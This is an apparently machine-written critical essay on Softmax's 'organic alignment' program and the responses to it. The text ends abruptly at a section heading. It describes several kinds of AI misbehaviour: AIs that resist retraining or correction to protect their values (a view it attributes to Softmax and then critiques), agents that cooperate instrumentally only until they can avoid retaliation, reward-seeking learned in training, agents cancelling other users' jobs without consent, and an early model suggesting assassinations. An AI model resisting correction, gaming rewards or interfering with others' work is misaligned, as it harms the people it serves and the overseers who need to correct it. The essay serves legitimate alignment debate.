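# Critiques and reception of Softmax's organic alignment program

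## What Softmax proposes and who has responded

Softmax is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin founded it and announced it in March 2025. It works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals that are good for people, or at least the goals their makers intended. Most large developers approach this by training models to follow instructions and a set of rules. Softmax wants AI systems to learn to care about the groups they belong to, humans included, and calls this organic alignment.

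Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and served for a few days in 2023 as interim chief executive of OpenAI, after its board dismissed Sam Altman. Goldstein co-founded the travel search company Hipmunk and then joined Michael Levin's laboratory at Tufts University to study how cells signal to one another. Bloomin built large computing systems at Google, Facebook and Asana for two decades. Softmax had about ten people at launch. Shear is chief executive, and the company's staff page, *Who we are*, now lists 21 people besides him and Bloomin. Goldstein has moved to the board with the title "Founder Emeritus".

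The staff page also has the shortest version of the company's thesis, which is that the kinds of agents that stay aligned with humans are the kinds that stay aligned with each other. An "agent" here is any system that acts in pursuit of goals. Without this claim, experiments on cooperation among AI agents would reveal little about how those agents would treat people.

### Organic and hierarchical alignment

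Softmax's mission page, *Align to flourish*, defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. Organic alignment, in its definition, occurs when individuals depend on one another and take on a further common goal, the healthy development and flourishing of the group as a whole. Softmax proposes an empirical science of how agents whose circumstances make them depend on one another come to want this shared goal.

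Softmax's main model is the multicellular organism. A liver cell and a muscle cell do very different things from day to day, but at a deeper level both work towards the organism's flourishing. The organism is a new individual whose goals are not a simple sum of its cells' goals. Softmax finds the same pattern in animal packs and in human families, teams and nations. People align with each other largely by intuition, helped by rituals, stories and flags. The mission page compares this to building without knowing structural physics, which works for smaller buildings but not for skyscrapers. The company wants a mathematical theory for alignment on a larger scale. Critics dispute how far the biological cases support the plan for AI.

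Shear's spoken explanations put more emphasis on alignment as a process that never finishes. In a November 2025 podcast conversation, reproduced with a transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, he objected to talk of "an aligned AI" because something can only be aligned *to* something else. In practice, he said, people usually mean aligned to the goals of whoever builds the system. He compared alignment to a family, which lasts only as long as its members keep repairing the ties between them. He thinks morality works similarly. As a strong moral realist, he believes there are moral truths to discover, and he cites the rejection of slavery as one such discovery. An AI with a fixed list of values could not make such discoveries, though Shear conceded that nobody yet knows how to build a system that can.

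Shear also distinguished a goal from the description of a goal. A typed instruction is only a string of characters, from which the AI must infer what the writer wanted. He therefore defines technical alignment as the capacity to infer the right goal from what the system observes, which requires understanding other minds, and then to act so that the goal comes about, which requires understanding the world. If either part fails, the goal that people meant to give the system hardly matters. This partly explains the company's interest in social training, since even an obedient AI needs to be good at understanding other agents.

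Softmax calls the opposing approach hierarchical alignment, which means making an AI follow rules or a person's intent. Shear also calls it control or steering. The mission page argues that every system of control is a hierarchy, because one part controls another, and that a hierarchy works well until the rules or the person at the top are wrong. On this view, that becomes more likely as the subordinate gets smarter, so control works best on a weak AI, when people need it least, and worst on a strong one. The page argues that organic alignment should improve as the agent gets smarter, because a smarter agent is more capable of aligning itself.

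The third step is plausible if it means that a flaw in a rule does more damage when the agent following it is more intelligent. The agent's intelligence does not make the rule wrong, but a more intelligent agent will see mistakes that the rule's author missed and act in situations the author never imagined. The claim for organic alignment is harder to accept as it stands. Intelligence may make an agent better *able* to align itself with a group, but the mission page gives no reason to think it makes the agent more willing. Shear's other objections to control, which concern bad users and the moral status of AI systems, belong to the wider dispute over obedience.

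### The plan, from small games to humans

Softmax's research begins in simple, game-like simulated worlds and uses multi-agent reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. In the multi-agent version, several programs learn in the same environment at the same time, so each one's best move changes as the others learn. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary and usually regard it as a nuisance, but Softmax regards it as a faithful model of what the programs must learn, because every member of a group has to work out its role while the others are still working out theirs.

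Softmax first aims to produce agents that can learn to align with each other in small groups, and to check that its theoretical tools work in this simple setting. If that succeeds, it expects each small group to form a larger and more capable agent, much as cells form a body. The collective behaviour of these larger agents then serves as the training environment for still more capable agents, which learn organic alignment at a larger scale. The company plans to repeat this cycle until its agents are complex enough to organically align with humans.

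Humans enter only at the last stage, and every earlier stage tests how artificial agents treat each other. Applying the results to people therefore depends on the thesis on the staff page. The mission page also sets no criterion for deciding when a group of agents has become a new agent, so it is hard to say in advance what would count as completing or failing the second stage.

Shear compares the training he proposes to that of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous variety of text, a stage called pre-training, and then tune it for a narrower job, such as answering questions politely. Shear likewise wants to train a model on a very wide range of social situations and then tune it to a particular one. He calls the result a surrogate model for cooperation. Breadth is attractive because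 an agent trained on thousands of different games has more need of a general understanding of other agents than one that can get by on tricks specific to a few games.

In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026), a member of Softmax's staff, makes a related argument. The essay is named after an online poll about a scenario in which everyone presses one of two buttons. Those who press red survive whatever happens, and those who press blue survive only if most people press blue. Agarwal observes that language models that answer quickly often choose blue, while models that reason at length more often choose red, because red is never the worse choice for the person pressing it. Agarwal does not treat the pattern as conclusive, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answer.

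The essay traces the difference to training. A model picks up human habits of cooperation from pre-training on human text and then tuning on ratings of its answers. Later training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, rewards the model for reducing a problem to its formal structure and finding the best move while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. Agarwal thinks models also need training that rewards them for reasoning well about other reasoners and for keeping cooperation going when incentives work against it, which the essay calls Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution. The essay's precedent is programming, where models learned to write some code by reading it and became much more reliable once they trained in environments that ran their code and returned the result.

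That precedent supports the general idea that practice with feedback adds something to reading. It is harder to apply to cooperation, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while how well an agent has cooperated is much harder to score. Even a score would not reveal why the agent cooperated. Agarwal concedes that a world of many agents could go badly, because an arms race could lead AI systems to learn faster how to defect and hide their motives.

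### What Softmax has released

The company has made one public attempt at such a score. Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a suite of games that award points to teams. The organisers draw the teams at random from a population of agents. Because the draw is random, an agent whose teams consistently outscore others probably contributes to their results, and is scored as a good teammate.

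In the first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They gather resources, manage energy and make objects called HEARTs while fending off a hostile swarm, the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only by moving and by showing a few emoji-like signs, so they have to guess their teammates' aims and make their own behaviour easy to read.

This design measures how well agents cooperate towards a goal that the game's designers have set. It cannot show whether an agent would take on a group's goal if it had a choice, which is the part of organic alignment that matters most for safety. Softmax presents the game as a beginning and plans later versions in which agents must develop shared goals, and eventually shared values, with human participants as well. The page announcing the benchmark includes no scores.

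The benchmark's entry in the public index of Python packages, PyPI's *cogames* (2026), marks the software as retired in a release from the end of May 2026 and directs users to a successor called Coworld. Softmax now describes itself as a universe of multiplayer games for humans and their coding agents, meaning AI systems that write and run programs. Users enter players in leagues, study the replays and improve their agents, or build new games. Softmax's *Observatory*, a catalogue from August 2026, listed 44 games, including *Cogs vs Clips* and a cooperative platform game in which players stand on each other to cross pits. Many of the others are contests with winners and losers, such as versions of Catan, Werewolf and StarCraft, and a battle royale called *Zero Sum* in which the members of the last surviving team must fight each other. These games exercise an agent's ability to model other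 minds, but they reward cooperation mainly where it helps somebody win. Softmax tells users that the cooperation and negotiation their agents practise will carry over into the real world, but offers no measurements to support this.

The company's writing also lacks experimental results. Softmax's *Essays and research* lists eight items dated between March 2025 and October 2026, and judging by their titles, none is an experimental paper. The newest are two essays by Bloomin and Shear from October 2026. "Origins of Trust" discusses where trust in AI systems comes from, and "The Field of AI Alignment" is the company's survey of the main approaches and their weak points. Softmax's *Media* includes a recorded technical overview from July 2025 of how the company uses multi-agent reinforcement learning to evolve cooperation. No paper on the company's list reports that its agents have completed the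 first stage of the plan.

### The reception so far

Outsiders have therefore responded mostly informally, to a mission statement, some essays and a number of interviews. The discussion started in March 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long discussed AI risk, under the heading *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment*. One commenter asked whether the method would lead agents to adopt cooperative values deeply or only for as long as cooperation served their other goals. The commenter saw no clear reason to expect deeper alignment than conventional training gives, and offered two guesses at the company's reasoning, labelling both extremely speculative: a human-like AI might rebel against the usual training methods, or an AI's good behaviour would be better evidence of good values if nobody pressed it directly to behave well.

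A second LessWrong post, *Alignment first, intelligence later*, was enthusiastic. Its author argued for starting with the alignment people want and growing intelligence to serve it, and presented Softmax as a lab doing this. The author disclosed being friends with the people at Softmax and receiving research funding from the company. In the comments, a reader raised two objections, called them very obvious, and said they had found nothing by Softmax that mentioned either. In another comment, a reader called the post too assertive and asked in what sense biological systems maintain alignment as they grow.

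The longest critique is Doom Debates' podcast episode *Emmett Shear (OpenAI Ex-Interim-CEO)'s New “Softmax” AI Alignment Plan* of 24 June 2025, which runs for an hour and 53 minutes. Its host, Liron Shapira, volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI and runs the show to warn the public of imminent extinction from advanced AI. He comments point by point on a recorded interview Shear gave to Sophia Aryan of the channel BuzzRobot, so Shear had no chance to reply.

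Patrick McKenzie, a writer and technologist, interviewed Shear in person at a conference in Berkeley in July 2025 and released the interview that September as the Complex Systems episode *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*. McKenzie describes himself as adjacent to the AI safety discussion rather than a core member of it, but early on he raised the awkward case of cancer, in which a cell stops serving the body and multiplies for itself.

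Shear described alignment as a process in a podcast episode released by the venture capital firm a16z on 17 November 2025. Erik Torenberg hosted it, and the other guest was Séb Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind. Krier shared Shear's dislike of permanently fixing a few values. But he separated the technical question of getting an AI to follow instructions from the question of whose values it should serve, and he was unsure what Shear's idea would look like in the AI systems of the time. Nathan Labenz republished the episode on his own podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, on 27 December. In his introduction, he called the approach easier said than done but said he was increasingly excited about such efforts.

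Krier and Labenz know the field well, but they were talking on podcasts, and the forum comments are brief first reactions to a new company. None of this is a technical evaluation. A search of preprints found no formal paper that assesses organic alignment, though one of the field's surveys might include a passage on it.

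## Whether cooperation learned in simulations would hold in superhuman AI

Softmax has not published its case as a formal argument, but Softmax's mission page contains four claims that would support it together:

1. Evolution aligns living things organically, so the method works.
2. Artificial agents can learn the same kind of alignment in simulated worlds.
3. What they learn there carries over to larger groups, to more capable agents and finally to humans.
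4. Greater intelligence makes this kind of alignment stronger.

The conclusion depends on all four. Cooperation among weak agents would offer little safety if it broke down once one of them could do well without the others.

### What evolution's record supports

The mission page describes organic alignment as the form that evolution has most often found for living things. The LessWrong commenter who asked how deep the cooperation would go accepted this only as weak evidence. Evolution cannot design anything from the top down, so the lack of top-down designs in nature may reflect how evolution works rather than a defect in such designs. Given this objection, evolution's record does not show that organic alignment is better than hierarchical alignment, but it still shows that a very large number of separate parts can come to act as one.

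How reassuring cell cooperation is as a precedent depends on how much selection it took. In the Complex Systems interview, McKenzie described a process of selection in which cells that stayed aligned with their organism propagated and the others did not. This went on for hundreds of millions of generations, and the surviving organisms still get cancer. AI developers cannot run that many generations in the real world, where failures hurt people, so the approach depends heavily on running them in simulation.

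Humans are a less reassuring example than cells. Shear told McKenzie that people took over the planet because they coordinate better than other animals, and that any other creature had better hope it is in the group of things humans like. By this account, a group's members can be extremely well aligned with each other and still be very dangerous to everyone outside it. Softmax's plan brings in humans only at its last stage, so the agents could become very good at cooperating before anyone knows whether they treat people as part of their group.

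Making humans part of a larger whole might not protect them either. In a published conversation about AI and cooperation, a participant who had recently met Shear and Bloomin in Kyoto compared the hope to symbiogenesis, in which a larger organism absorbs a smaller one and makes it part of itself, as happened with the mitochondria that power our cells. The participant thought this might be more stable than ordinary symbiosis, which tends to end with one agent in control, and argued that a mitochondrion keeps some agency even though the outer cell represents it. The other participant, who had only a rough idea of Shear's work, expected humans in that position to become irrelevant, a result that people today would find horrifying. Biology cannot settle this disagreement, because it shows that parts can persist inside a whole but not that humans would keep what they value.

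### Deep and instrumental cooperation

Agents can learn to cooperate in games, but the dispute is over whether that cooperation is instrumental, lasting only while it serves their other goals, or deep, meaning that they value their partner's welfare for its own sake. Deep cooperation is close to what Shear means by care.

An invented example shows the difference precisely. Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each choosing in every round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Once an agent defects, its partner defects in every later round. Each agent values a point in the next round at a fraction *d* of a point now. This fraction is the agent's discount factor, and a patient agent has a high one.

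A selfish agent with discount factor *d* that always cooperates collects 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, or 3/(1 − *d*) in total. If it defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round of mutual defection, or 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when *d* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 cooperates and looks like a perfect teammate. Suppose it then becomes powerful enough to get 2.5 points from mutual defection instead of 1. The threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8, and the agent defects even though its goals have not changed.

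An agent that adds 0.7 of its partner's points to its own values mutual cooperation at 3 + 2.1 = 5.1 and exploiting the partner at 5. It has no reason to defect even in a single round, so the extra power makes no difference. But if the payoff for exploiting the partner rises from 5 to 8, this level of care no longer prevents defection in a single round. Preventing it would take a weight of at least 5/3, which means valuing the partner's points more than its own. An agent with a weight of 0.7 would still cooperate for fear of retaliation, but only until it could prevent the retaliation.

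| Agent (discount factor 0.7) | Situation | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Mutual defection pays it 1 | 10.0 | 7.3 | Cooperates |
| Selfish | Mutual defection pays it 2.5 | 10.0 | 10.8 | Defects |
| Weights partner by 0.7 | Same, temptation 5 | 17.0 | 12.5 | Cooperates |
| Weights partner by 0.7 | Same, temptation 8 | 17.0 | 15.5 | Cooperates |
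| Weights partner by 0.7 | Temptation 8, partner keeps cooperating because it cannot retaliate | 17.0 | 26.7 | Defects |

The selfish agent and the caring one behave identically until the payoffs change, so nobody can tell from a good record in a game which of them the training produced. The example doesn't show which kind Softmax's training would produce, or whether how much an agent cares about others would stay constant as it learned. Softmax could test its agents by training them, then raising the payoff for defecting or disabling retaliation, and seeing which ones still cooperate. A selfish agent that recognised the test could still cooperate just to pass it.

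### What varied training might teach

No published study has tested Softmax's agents in this way. The relevant recent research used other systems and concerns general tendencies of reinforcement learning.

An AI trained in a small simulated world can learn the wrong lesson without anyone noticing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. The broad training that Shear wants should eliminate narrow tricks like this one, but any strategy that works in every game will survive. Caring about teammates is only one candidate. Another is reward-seeking, which means working out what the scoring system rewards and doing that.

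Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, expresses this worry mathematically. It introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

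The same mathematics could also favour Softmax. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested a simple simulated learner that was rewarded for the quality of its actions. The experimenters gave it an additional trait that was not part of the reward, and varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how selection changes a trait's average, tracked the changes very well. If caring agents score better, care could spread in this way without being rewarded directly. So could skill at working out what the scorer rewards, and variety alone does not determine which of the two spreads.

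The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes large models seek reward is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run and taught each that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Reward-seeking is therefore a risk of this training but not a certain result.

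Developers can also train for care more directly. OpenAI built a set of realistic conversations that test traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare under pressure, and rewarded a model for showing those traits. The company reports that a small amount of this training improved behaviour beyond the situations in the training set. This result supports the idea that training can instil something like care, but it weakens the claim that simulated societies are needed, because OpenAI simply rewarded the traits it wanted.

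### From small groups to larger ones

The third premise depends on small groups coming to act as larger agents. Shear told McKenzie that one could recognise when a group has become a whole by measuring how much each level, from the part to the group, contributes to predicting behaviour. He said Softmax had sponsored work on such a measure, called Causal Emergence 2.0. The measure still took too much computation to be practical. Even a perfect version would detect only that the parts work as a unit, which could still pursue bad ends.

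Two studies of teams built from current language models suggest that a team of good agents is not automatically a good team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both, so the agents had to choose. The team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, and with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the gap was 59 percentage points.

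The team members had no bad intentions. Each kept to its assigned piece, and they were less likely than a single agent to test the whole system, notice that it was missing patients or fix it. Differences in these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between team and single agent. Neither reviewing each other's work nor a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the coordinator write down the safety requirements. That looks more like hierarchy than organic alignment, although Shear could answer that these agents lacked the training he proposes, which would teach them to see themselves as parts of a whole.

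More capable models did not consistently have smaller gaps. On the sepsis job, the two weakest models had gaps of about 1 and 5 points, far smaller than Mythos Preview's. On a second job, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. Srinivasan and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models and treated a single agent's choices as the standard of good behaviour. Their results are still evidence that more capable agents do not always make safer teams.

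*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to a society, in which each agent served a different person and all drew on a shared resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one of its four settings, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Larger teams were also more passive. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted was 66% in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen.

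Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is a problem for any benchmark that judges teammates by their team's results, as Softmax's does, because an agent can raise the group's score by interfering with other members' work.

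Paliskara and colleagues also found that a team does not always need a coordinator. In a setting where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, better shared instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% achieved with a coordinator. This suggests that agents of equal rank can work well together once they share the right priorities. But humans wrote the priorities here, whereas Softmax hopes that agents will arrive at them by themselves.

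These agents were also all far too weak to overpower the people they worked for. In the conversation about symbiogenesis, the sceptical participant accepted that games such as Softmax's *Cogs vs Clips* can provide useful data, but doubted that results from toy systems would transfer to systems that understand their situation and know they could defeat humans. The worked example illustrates this concern, since the selfish agent switched only when its power changed.

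### Cancer, coups and the attractor basin

Shear's case for the last premise rests on attractor basins, sets of states from which a system tends to return to the same stable pattern, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a nudge. Shear told McKenzie that a healthy cell has some model of itself and of the body it belongs to, and acts to remain part of that body. A cell exposed to a substance that might turn it cancerous will often destroy itself. He thinks dogs are also aware of belonging to a pack, and humans can go further and choose which groups to join. He wants AI to have at least this human level of awareness, because a system without it could not cope with belonging to many groups whose interests conflict. However, an AI that can choose its groups could also decide to leave one.

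McKenzie raised cancer as a case where the biological intuition fails. Shear replied that cells mostly avoid becoming cancerous because they "care" about the whole, and that the immune system exists to catch the exceptions, as police do among people. He expected some AIs to go wrong too. He did not expect every AI to refuse a chance to become all-powerful, but he hoped most would, just as he would refuse to press a button that made him a god but also made him stop loving his family.

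Shear made a similar case to the LessWrong commenter on Twitter. He wrote that once an agent is in the shared basin, getting smarter helps it stay there, but every agent must keep realigning itself and could make a mistake at any step. He summarized the difference by saying that organic alignment fails like cancer and hierarchical alignment fails like a coup. The commenter thought this might mean accepting more small disasters in return for fewer large ones, but doubted that Shear would put it that way.

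The commenter also pointed out that mainstream researchers look for the same kind of basin. Scalable oversight, for example, uses AI systems to help people supervise more capable ones, so that supervision improves along with the systems. If it works, smarter systems are better aligned under that approach too. A larger basin, or an easier way into it, would distinguish Softmax's method, but the commenter could only guess why a diverse group of agents might provide one. Shear's claim covers only an agent that already wants to remain in the group.

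The commenter also asked whether the basin would remain stable if attacking were much easier than defending. Shear answered that organic alignment needs both cells that try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI trying to become a singleton, a single agent in control of everything, has "already gone cancerous." The commenter objected that if the balance favours the attacker too strongly, the defence is very weak and gives a false sense of security.

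I think the commenter has the better of this point.

Calling the goal cancerous explains why a well-aligned AI would reject it, but would not stop an AI that has adopted it. Shear imagines hundreds of millions or even billions of AIs, each caring for its own surroundings. If one in a million of 300 million went wrong, there would be 300 rogue AIs, and safety would depend on whether the others could contain them. The others would have the advantage because of their numbers, unless a single rogue AI could do irreversible harm before they responded. AIs with similar training might also fail in the same way at the same time, so the AIs needed to contain the rogue ones could go wrong too.

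Competition could weaken the group even without an attack. The sceptic in the symbiogenesis conversation argued that agents which devote fewer resources to looking after humans will gradually outcompete those that devote more, unless the strongest agents jointly punish defectors. The other participant agreed about the danger and proposed first building communities with strong defences. On this view, maintaining care for humans requires an enforcement system that can keep up with the group's most capable members, and Softmax has not described one for AI.

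### Whether the program can finish in time

Organic alignment also requires AI that never stops learning, because the groups it belongs to keep changing. Shear told McKenzie that nobody knows how to keep a model learning indefinitely without it losing what it knew or becoming rigid. He proposes accepting that such systems will age and having them produce successors. He expects these systems to be normally at about human level, though potentially superhuman. If so, the most powerful systems might be tools that other companies built by other methods, and Softmax's agents would have to coexist with them.

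McKenzie asked Shear how anyone could get AI to cooperate on a large scale in the time available. Human societies took all of recorded history to learn to do this, while people at the conference thought there might be three years left to do the same for AI, or perhaps 15. Shear replied that an AI has to learn its place in a particular community and can be aligned with humanity only through the smaller groups it belongs to. He did not say how long this would take.

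The interview took place in July 2025, so the shorter of those estimates ends in July 2028. Softmax would need to complete several stages before then, and it has not reported finishing the first.

Later in the interview, McKenzie asked how much of the challenge was for regulators. Shear said he would accept a legal cap on how powerful AI tools can become and a ban on building centralised control into them. He said such a law would buy some time, but that the work on organic alignment itself is almost entirely engineering. A cap would help only if it held back the strongest developers until that engineering was done, and Shear did not estimate how long that would take.

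## Whether an AI that cares is safer than one that obeys

Nobody has yet shown that training can produce an AI whose care for others would outlast its need for them. Shear thinks people have to try anyway, because he expects every alternative to end badly. He argued this most fully in the conversation with Krier that The Cognitive Revolution republished, where he considered the kinds of powerful AI people might build and rejected all but the kind that cares about others.

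### Shear's four cases

Shear divides AI systems into tools and beings. He uses "being" for something that has a sense of itself and experiences that matter, and he thinks a tool can be extremely intelligent without either. He sees a gradual scale between the two and counts even a fly as a being. He was less consistent about chatbots. He said he predicts ChatGPT and Claude better when he treats them as beings, but later said that chatbots are not beings yet because they lack a coherent self.

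He begins with an extremely powerful tool that nobody can control. It might do anything, and hardly anyone disputes that this is dangerous.

Shear thinks a tool that people can control is also dangerous, because of what they would ask for. Great power usually depends on getting many other people to listen. A mad king does damage, but eventually his subjects ignore him or somebody kills him. The owner of an obedient superhuman AI would not need anyone else's cooperation, and even a well-meaning owner has limited wisdom. Shear compares such tools to atomic bombs, which he would not hand out to everybody. He told McKenzie on Complex Systems that an AI that does what the user really wants is better than one that takes the user's words literally, but that both lead to the same bad outcome.

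A powerful AI that is a being rather than a tool is dangerous if its goals conflict with people's. A being that cares about people might usually do as they ask but would refuse to do something really bad. Shear considers a being that cares the only good outcome. He admits that this is much harder to achieve than a steerable tool, and he wants developers to keep building steerable tools with less than human intelligence.

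### Options the four cases leave out

The case against controllable tools is the easiest to dispute, because developers can train a tool to refuse. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI News Crossover*, recorded with Shapira days after Softmax's launch, Labenz described testing an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that had no such training. When he told it that he would do whatever it took to slow AI down, it suggested kidnapping and assassinating industry leaders. AI companies now train their public models to be harmless as well as helpful, which has not required turning them into beings.

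A tool that refuses bad users still obeys whoever writes its rules, and Shear objects to that too. He asked McKenzie to imagine a car, a toaster and a house that all obeyed the chain of command of a government or a company. This is a serious worry about concentrated power, but organic alignment does not fully escape it, because somebody still has to choose the simulated worlds in which the agents learn what to care about. The commenter in *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment* guessed that the method only softens the original supervisor's influence into something more like a starting bias.

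Labenz raised Eric Drexler's proposal for "comprehensive AI services" as another possibility. Drexler would build many systems, each superhuman at one job but without broad abilities. Labenz said that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not scare him however good it gets, but he would worry more if somebody combined that skill with a broad range of others. Narrowness would make it harder for a system to take over but would do less to prevent misuse, since a system that excelled only at designing pathogens would still be terrible to give to everyone.

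People could also choose not to build superhuman AI. Shear mentioned this option and dismissed it as unrealistic. This political judgement is in tension with his other statements. He told Krier that some tools are so powerful that even a whole society should not build them, and he has said that he would accept a legal cap on tools. If such a cap could be enforced, people would have a safe option that did not require building a caring AI.

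### Krier's view of AI as a tool

Krier agrees with Shear that people discover their values over time. He compares the process to liberal democracy, which lets people with conflicting ideas live together and argue. But he thinks an AI could have general or even superhuman intelligence and still be a tool. He sees such systems as extensions of human agency, and considers it almost a category error to ask how people should live alongside them. He said an AI might pursue long-term goals much as a person does without raising the same moral questions, just as a model that outputs "I'm hungry" is not in the position of a hungry human.

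Shear asked what Krier would have to observe to change his mind about an AI running on silicon. Shear said that a belief no observation could change is an article of faith, and that anyone who denies moral respect to something that might be a being should find the question urgent. Krier said he was open to changing his mind but had no clear answer. He did say that outward behaviour would not be enough to convince him, and that he would also want to look inside the system.

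Shear would also examine a system's internal activity, because he counts it as part of the system's behaviour. He would search for states that the system keeps working to return to, then for further layers in which it models those states and its own movement between them. A second layer would suggest pleasure and pain, and six layers would make him seriously consider the system a thinking being. He is certain that current language models do not have all six. His test is more specific than anything Krier offered, but it relies on a contested theory of experience. Krier doubts that the right computation is enough to produce experience.

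When Shear warned of a moral disaster if Krier was wrong, Krier answered that mistakes in either direction have downsides. People might keep a being as a slave because they took it for a tool, or they might stop a tool from working around the clock because they took it for a being, even though nobody would suffer from the work.

The safety argument does not depend on whether machines can be aware. Shear told McKenzie that it doesn't matter whether he is right about that, as long as people can make an AI that acts like an agent with its own opinions about what is wise. An AI with no experiences might do that. Krier's position does not answer Shear's worry about unwise owners, because a powerful tool can do great harm whether or not it feels anything. Krier's comparison with liberal democracy suggests that institutions should deal with such owners, but he did not explain how they would restrain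 someone who controlled a superhuman tool.

### Specifications and corrigibility

A critic commenting on the enthusiastic LessWrong post guessed that it used "alignment" to mean something like being nice. The critic wanted an AI that precisely follows a specification, a written description of how it should behave, and that is corrigible, meaning willing to let its developers correct, retrain or shut it down. The critic could not see how Softmax's training in simulated worlds would lead to either.

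The person who replied called the argument "our view", and so presumably spoke for Softmax. They conceded that the approach cannot produce an AI that matches a fixed specification, and said that this was intentional. They argued that a specification of good behaviour is a model of goodness, that every model breaks down in conditions far enough from those it was made for, and that superintelligence would create such conditions. They also rejected corrigibility as a solution, taking it to mean that the AI does whatever its controllers want. Sooner or later, they argued, the controllers would want something bad, give a careless order or be misunderstood, and a very powerful system would act on it. They concluded that the only stable solution is an AI that chooses to care about people and endorses that choice on reflection.

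The critic agreed that reflective endorsement matters, at least eventually, but thought an AI could have it and still be corrigible and reliably follow a specification. Humans often endorse complicated or short-sighted drives on reflection, so an AI might likewise endorse being corrigible. The critic did not want to pursue the wider argument.

Shear gave McKenzie a good illustration of the trouble with rules. In a work-to-rule strike, employees do exactly what their instructions require, and almost any organisation stops functioning, because workers normally adapt the instructions to circumstances. But those workers normally use their judgement within a set of instructions, which their managers can rewrite when they fail. This arrangement is closer to the critic's combination of judgement and correction than to giving up specifications.

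The reply's objection also applies to care. An agent that has learned what helps its group has also learned a model, which could fail in unfamiliar conditions. Softmax's solution is for the agent to keep learning. Developers can likewise keep revising a specification, provided the AI is corrigible and lets them.

A corrigible AI doesn't have to obey every order. It could refuse to help make nerve gas and still allow its developers to switch it off. Shear's case for an AI that can say no supports that kind of refusal, but it gives much less reason to want an AI that resists being switched off.

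### Changes an AI would reject

Shear wants agents that can reject some changes to themselves. He described a pill that turns whoever takes it into a vampire who kills and tortures people and feels great about it. A sensible person would still refuse the pill because they don't now endorse what they would become. Shear thinks current agents are bad at foreseeing that an action will give them goals they would not endorse, and he wants social training to fix this.

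The ability to protect its values would guard an AI against value drift, a gradual movement away from the values it was meant to have. But if the AI had learned to value the wrong thing, it would see retraining as a threat to its values, like the vampire pill. The better it was at protecting those values, the harder it would be to correct.

Whether people are safer with an AI that developers can change depends on how often the developers would fix bad values and how often they would ruin good ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI has learned values that would lead to disaster. If nobody can change it, the risk of disaster is 20%. If developers can change it, suppose they fix half of the bad cases but also turn a good AI into a disastrous one 5% of the time, through error or malice. The risk is then 10% from bad values they missed plus 4% from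 good values they ruined (5% of the remaining 80%), or 14% in total, so people are safer if developers can change the AI. If the developers ruin a good AI 20% of the time, however, the total is 10% + 16% = 26%, and people would be safer with an AI that nobody could change.

More generally, let *w* be the chance that the AI's values are bad, *f* the share of bad cases that developers fix and *u* the chance that they ruin a good AI. Correction helps when *wf* is greater than (1 − *w*)*u*. In the example, it stops helping when *u* reaches 12.5%. If only 2% of AIs had bad values, that threshold would fall to about 1%.

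Shear emphasizes the risk of human control because he doubts that anyone is wise enough to control a powerful system. His critics worry more that the AI's own values could be bad. Giving up the ability to correct an AI is reasonable only with strong evidence that its values are good, and that evidence does not yet exist for a new kind of AI.

### Tyrants and parasites

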